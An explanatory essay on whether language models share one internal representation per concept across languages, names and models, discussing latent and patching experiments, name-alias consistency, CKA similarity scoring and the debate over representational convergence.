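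The team then changed parts of the computation separately. When it suppressed the latents for opposites and activated latents for synonyms taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in each language. Replacing the latents for smallness with latents for heat made the model give the opposite of "hot", and replacing the latents for the prompt's language changed the language of the answer. A latent that meant "synonym, in English" should not have worked in Chinese, so this is good evidence that the same latents represent "synonym" in both languages. But the swap to synonyms took effect only at about four times the latents' normal activation, so it may not show what they normally do.

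To test more than one question, the team took paragraphs on many topics, with French and Chinese translations. For each pair of texts, it divided the number of latents active in both by the number active in either. If each text activates 100 latents and 50 are the same, the overlap is 50/150, or one third. The overlap between languages was much higher in the middle layers than in the first and last layers, as we would expect if a model turns words into concepts and then back into words. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its latents between languages that a smaller model does.

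The overlap also grows with the length of the text. This could happen for uninteresting reasons, such as latents responding to a word's position. Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, tested for this by comparing single sentences from English paragraphs with their French translations. The last sentences overlapped more than the first, even though they were not longer on average. In unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences overlapped less than the first. Jermyn and Gurnee call this result preliminary, but it suggests that the model builds a fuller representation of what the two texts have in common as it processes more text.

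English still has a privileged role in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where latents for largeness often have stronger direct effects on English words than on French or Chinese ones. But Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained models on different mixtures of languages and found the same kind of shared space even in models trained without English. Sharing therefore doesn't require translation into English or any other dominant language, although a dominant language may influence which representations languages share.

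### Changing the concept but not the language

Latents depend on the dictionary that researchers train, so it helps to have evidence from a method that doesn't use one. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used patching on Llama 2 7B. Each prompt gave five examples of translated words and then a new word. One prompt asked for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and the other for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". Dumas and colleagues copied the activation vector at the last token of the first prompt into the second prompt, at one layer at a time:

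| Layer of the patch | What the model then wrote |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

In layers 12 to 16, the vector already encodes the instruction to answer in Italian, but not yet the word to translate. The language of the answer can therefore change while the concept stays the same.

The model could still have a different representation of a book for each language, with a separate rule for translating each one into Chinese. To test this, Dumas and colleagues averaged the vectors at the word for "book" from prompts in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and used the result to replace the vectors at the French word for "lemon". They reasoned that this mixture would confuse the model if the representations were language-specific. Instead, the model gave the Chinese word for "book" a higher probability than when the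 vectors came from one language. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages did not produce this increase. Several other models behaved the same way.

One of the five source languages was Chinese, which was also the language of the answer, so the Chinese vectors may explain some of the gain. Dumas and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment, where they averaged vectors from Korean, Japanese, Estonian and Finnish words and put the average into a prompt that asked for a definition in French. The definitions were about as good as those the model gave for the French word itself.

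Averaging could also work if each language had its own direction. Suppose the model represents a book as (1, 0) in German text and as (0, 1) in Spanish text, and a later layer uses the sum of the two numbers to set how strongly the model predicts the Chinese word. The sum is 1 for German, for Spanish and for their average, (0.5, 0.5). If every later layer used only the sum, we could call (1, 1) the single vehicle for books, as with the patterns for coffee. If some layers used only the first number, the German and Spanish representations would have different effects, which would weaken the case for a single vehicle. To help settle this, researchers could erase a direction found in Spanish prompts and check whether the model can still translate from German.

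The experiments used simple words, mostly for things one can draw. Dumas and colleagues note that they didn't study concepts tied to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods and close to nature.

### Two names for one person

Frege cases are a harder test than translations of "book", because someone can know two names well without knowing that they belong to the same person. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on pairs of names in which one name redirects to the Wikipedia article titled with the other. Each pair was used in two questions about the same fact that differed only in the name. Pythia 12B correctly identified David Guetta as a DJ, but identified Jack Back, Guetta's pseudonym, as an actor. It named the wrong sport for José García Castro and the right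 one for Pepillo II, another name for the same player.

None of the models was fully consistent, though larger ones tended to do better. Small differences in spelling and punctuation had the least effect, while abbreviations such as "NYT" for *The New York Times* were especially difficult. Nishida and colleagues counted two wrong answers as consistent even if they were different, so the true effect of changing a name may be larger than they reported.

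Models did better on names that occur often in their training text, but they also tended to do better on a person's rare name if that person's other names occur often. If a model stored separate facts for each name, the frequency of the other names should make no difference. Nishida and colleagues conclude that a model's knowledge of a person depends partly, but not entirely, on which name is used.

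The wrong answer about Jack Back has several possible explanations. The model might have two unconnected representations of Guetta, as Oedipus had of his mother. It might have a single representation that the name "Jack Back" fails to activate. Or it might never have learned who Jack Back is, and have defaulted to a common occupation. Only the first would be a Frege case. A better test would use a person about whom the model has learned one fact only under one name and a different fact only under another. Researchers could then patch the vector for one name into questions about the other and see which facts the model could then produce.

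If content is reference, two representations of Guetta would break the rule of one vehicle per content, as with the morning star and the evening star. They would not break it if content is Frege's sense, the way a referent is presented. But counting contents by sense creates a problem for translations. *From Form(s) to Meaning* (2024) treats translation and paraphrase as changes of wording that may change the sense but keep the reference. If "small" and "petit" differ in sense, the latent that responds to both is one vehicle with two contents. Someone who wants a model to be one-to-one therefore needs a way of counting contents that works for both names and translations.

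### Several latents and several routes

Anthropic's team often had to group several latents under one label. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku was given a description of a pregnant patient whose symptoms suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous condition that involves high blood pressure. Of the latents the team labelled "preeclampsia", some were most active on the word itself, some on discussions of the condition's symptoms and some on any text about the condition. Many latents also seemed to be active only on the word "small". Such latents may have slightly different contents, or the dictionary may have split one direction into several, so a shared label isn't enough to show that one content has several vehicles.

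Beckmann and Queloz argue that language models differ from people in how much they use dissimilar mechanisms in parallel. To add 36 and 59, for example, Claude 3.5 Haiku used one route to estimate that the sum was near 92 and another to work out that it ended in 5, then combined the results to get 95. These routes represent different properties of the sum, so they aren't evidence against each content having a single vehicle.

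One latent on the second route seems to be reused in different contexts. It represents adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and it was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in citations of academic journals. In one citation, the model could predict the year from the journal's volume number and founding date. When the team swapped this latent for one that represents adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

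Othello-GPT, a small model that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, is a harder case for the one-vehicle claim. It has an internal representation of the board, and altering that representation changes the model's moves. In the last few moves of a game, however, the model seems to rely on it less. Researchers suspected that this happens because simpler rules take less computation as the board fills up. The same move could then come from the board representation in one game and from a shortcut in another. This complicates erasure tests. If a model still gives the right answer after researchers erase a direction, it may have a second vehicle for the same content, or it may have a route that doesn't need that content.

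### Scoring the similarity of two models

Two models rarely have matching axes, so researchers compare how each one arranges the same inputs. Laakso and Cottrell correlated the distances between inputs in one model with those in the other. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses dot products instead of distances. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* describes CKA as the de facto standard in machine learning, though neuroscientists and AI researchers have more than 30 methods available.

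To compute CKA, we subtract each model's average vector from all its vectors. For each model, we then make a table of the dot products between every pair of inputs. If Kᵢⱼ is the first model's entry for inputs i and j, and Lᵢⱼ is the second model's, the score is

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

This is the cosine similarity of the two tables, with each treated as one long vector. It is 1 if one table is a positive multiple of the other. Rotating or doubling all of one model's vectors does not change it.

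A small example shows how easily the score can mislead. Suppose each model has only one number per input, and the averages are already zero:

| Input | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 |
| Dog | 1 | −2 |
| Car | −2 | 1 |

Model A groups cats with dogs, and model B groups cats with cars. The products of matching entries in the two tables add up to 9, and the squares of the entries in each table add up to 36. CKA is 9/36, or 0.25, even though the models group the inputs differently. If we shuffled model B's labels at random, a third of the shuffles would score 1 and the rest 0.25. The average would be 0.5, so a score of 0.5 here would be no better than chance.

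### Do models converge?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposed that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from text and others from images. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) repeated the main test, in which a vision model processes 1,024 images and a language model processes their captions. For each image, the test counts how many of its ten nearest neighbours in the vision model match the ten nearest neighbours of its caption in the language model. Both this overlap and centered kernel alignment (CKA), another measure of similarity, were higher for more capable language models.

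Gröger and colleagues showed that such scores can rise even when the models have nothing in common. For a fixed number of inputs, the CKA of two unrelated sets of vectors grows with the number of dimensions, which is higher in larger models. Larger models also have more layers, and researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, while two with 32 layers each allow 1,024, so the larger pair is more likely to get a high score by chance. The neighbour test has a much lower baseline, because unrelated models would share only about 1 percent of their neighbours in any one comparison.

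To correct for chance, Gröger and colleagues paired the captions with random images and repeated the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best layers. If c is the score that about 5 percent of these random pairings exceed, the corrected score is

(observed score − c) / (1 − c)

or zero if the observed score is below c. For example, an observed score of 0.5 becomes 0.17 if c is 0.4.

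Across 204 pairs of models, the correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on local neighbourhoods but not on the distances within them, and they call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. A correlation of 0.85 means that overlap tends to rise with the language model's ability, but it doesn't measure how much the models agree. It could be that high even if the average overlap rose only from one neighbour in ten to two in ten.

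*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and uses them. The paper adds a global measure that ignores exact distances. It joins all the points in each model into the network with the smallest possible total length, called a minimum spanning tree, and counts the links that both models share. After the correction for chance, this overlap also rose with model size.

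They then gave less credit to a shared link or neighbour if the two models disagreed about its distance. At one setting, where a 10 percent disagreement reduced the credit to 0.39, the local score fell to 39 percent of its original value and the global score to 35 percent. At stricter settings, the tendency of larger models to agree more also weakened. These results suggest that models converge on which things are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart they are.

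Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, doubt that the tree is a separate test of global structure. A minimum spanning tree always links each point to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88 percent of the links that the vision and language models shared. The other links matched more often than chance, but Shi and colleagues did not establish a trend with size.

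Shi and colleagues also question the evidence against global convergence. CKA no longer rose with language model size when researchers corrected the highest score over all layers for chance, but the level this score reaches by chance differs between models. When Shi and colleagues instead compared models at a fixed layer, in the middle or at the end, corrected CKA still tended to rise with language model size. Whether models converge on a global arrangement therefore remains open.

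Researchers also disagree about how well neighbourhoods match across models. In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), Koepke and colleagues found that the overlap collapses on larger collections of images and captions, and concluded that models share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to keeping the number of neighbours fixed as the collection grows. Ten neighbours are the nearest 1 percent of 1,000 points but the nearest 0.01 percent of 100,000, so the larger test requires much finer agreement. In some of their comparisons, the overlap stayed nearly stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection. Agreement on fairly broad neighbourhoods is therefore the best-supported part of the convergence claim.

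These tests compare whole scenes. The language model's vector for a caption is an average over the caption's tokens, so a high score doesn't show whether either model has a single representation of bridges. Hu and colleagues compared models on single words. They found that agreement between models on how a prompt changes the words' representations correlated more strongly with the models' scores on a knowledge test (0.78) than with their size (0.31).

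### Translating without a dictionary

All these scores require researchers to know which inputs correspond. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha and colleagues trained a translator between two models that each turn a whole text into one vector, without using any pairs of vectors for the same text. Training favoured translations that a second network couldn't tell apart from the target model's real vectors, and that could be translated back to the original vectors. The translated vectors came close to those the target model produced for the same texts.

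This helps with a difficulty for the relational view. Comparing a word's neighbours in two models seems to require matching the neighbours first, but if an arrangement is irregular enough, its shape can determine all the matches at once. In the earlier example with two invented networks, the distances between cat, dog and car were 3, 6 and 6.7 in both, so only one way of matching the points preserves them. If all three distances were equal, all six possible ways would preserve them.

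The final comparison checks whether the translator puts each text where the target model puts that text. A very flexible translator could map almost any set of vectors onto any other, which was the problem with flexible maps in causal abstraction, but flexibility alone would not make the individual texts match. The result is therefore strong evidence that these models share structure. It does not show whether that structure comes from the world or from regularities in the kinds of text both models learned from.

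### From shared structure to shared content

On the relational view, if two models give a word the same neighbours, the word has, to some extent, the same meaning in both. This view assumes that closeness between vectors is closeness in meaning, but unlike other theories of content, it requires no further link to the world. *The Concept of Representation in ML* objects that similarity scores can show that two systems organise their inputs alike, but not why a state in either system has one content rather than another. The evidence for convergence also fits the more modest claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

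Suppose a vision model's vector for a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge has the same neighbours as a language model's vector for the caption. The vision model might still represent how the bridge looks, while the language model represents what people write about it. A causal theorist could conclude that both represent the bridge by assuming that content comes from the common cause of the photograph and the caption. A functional theorist would need evidence that training favoured both vectors because they track the bridge. Either claim could be true, but the matching neighbours are not evidence for either.

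Similarity scores alone do not establish whether two models' representations have the same content. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe two communities whose texts are identical but mean different things. Models trained on those texts would get the maximum score on every measure of similarity, but their words could still differ in content. A low score does not rule out shared content either. Townsend's face-recognition networks arranged the same people differently, but on a causal theory they can still represent the same people.

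Huh and colleagues think models become alike because they approximate the same reality. If this is right, the models' states have common causes in the world, which would supply the missing premise. But the images and captions also come from people who chose what to photograph and how to describe it, and those choices could explain the convergence instead. To separate these explanations, researchers could study things that people habitually group together although they have little else in common, and test whether more capable models still group them.
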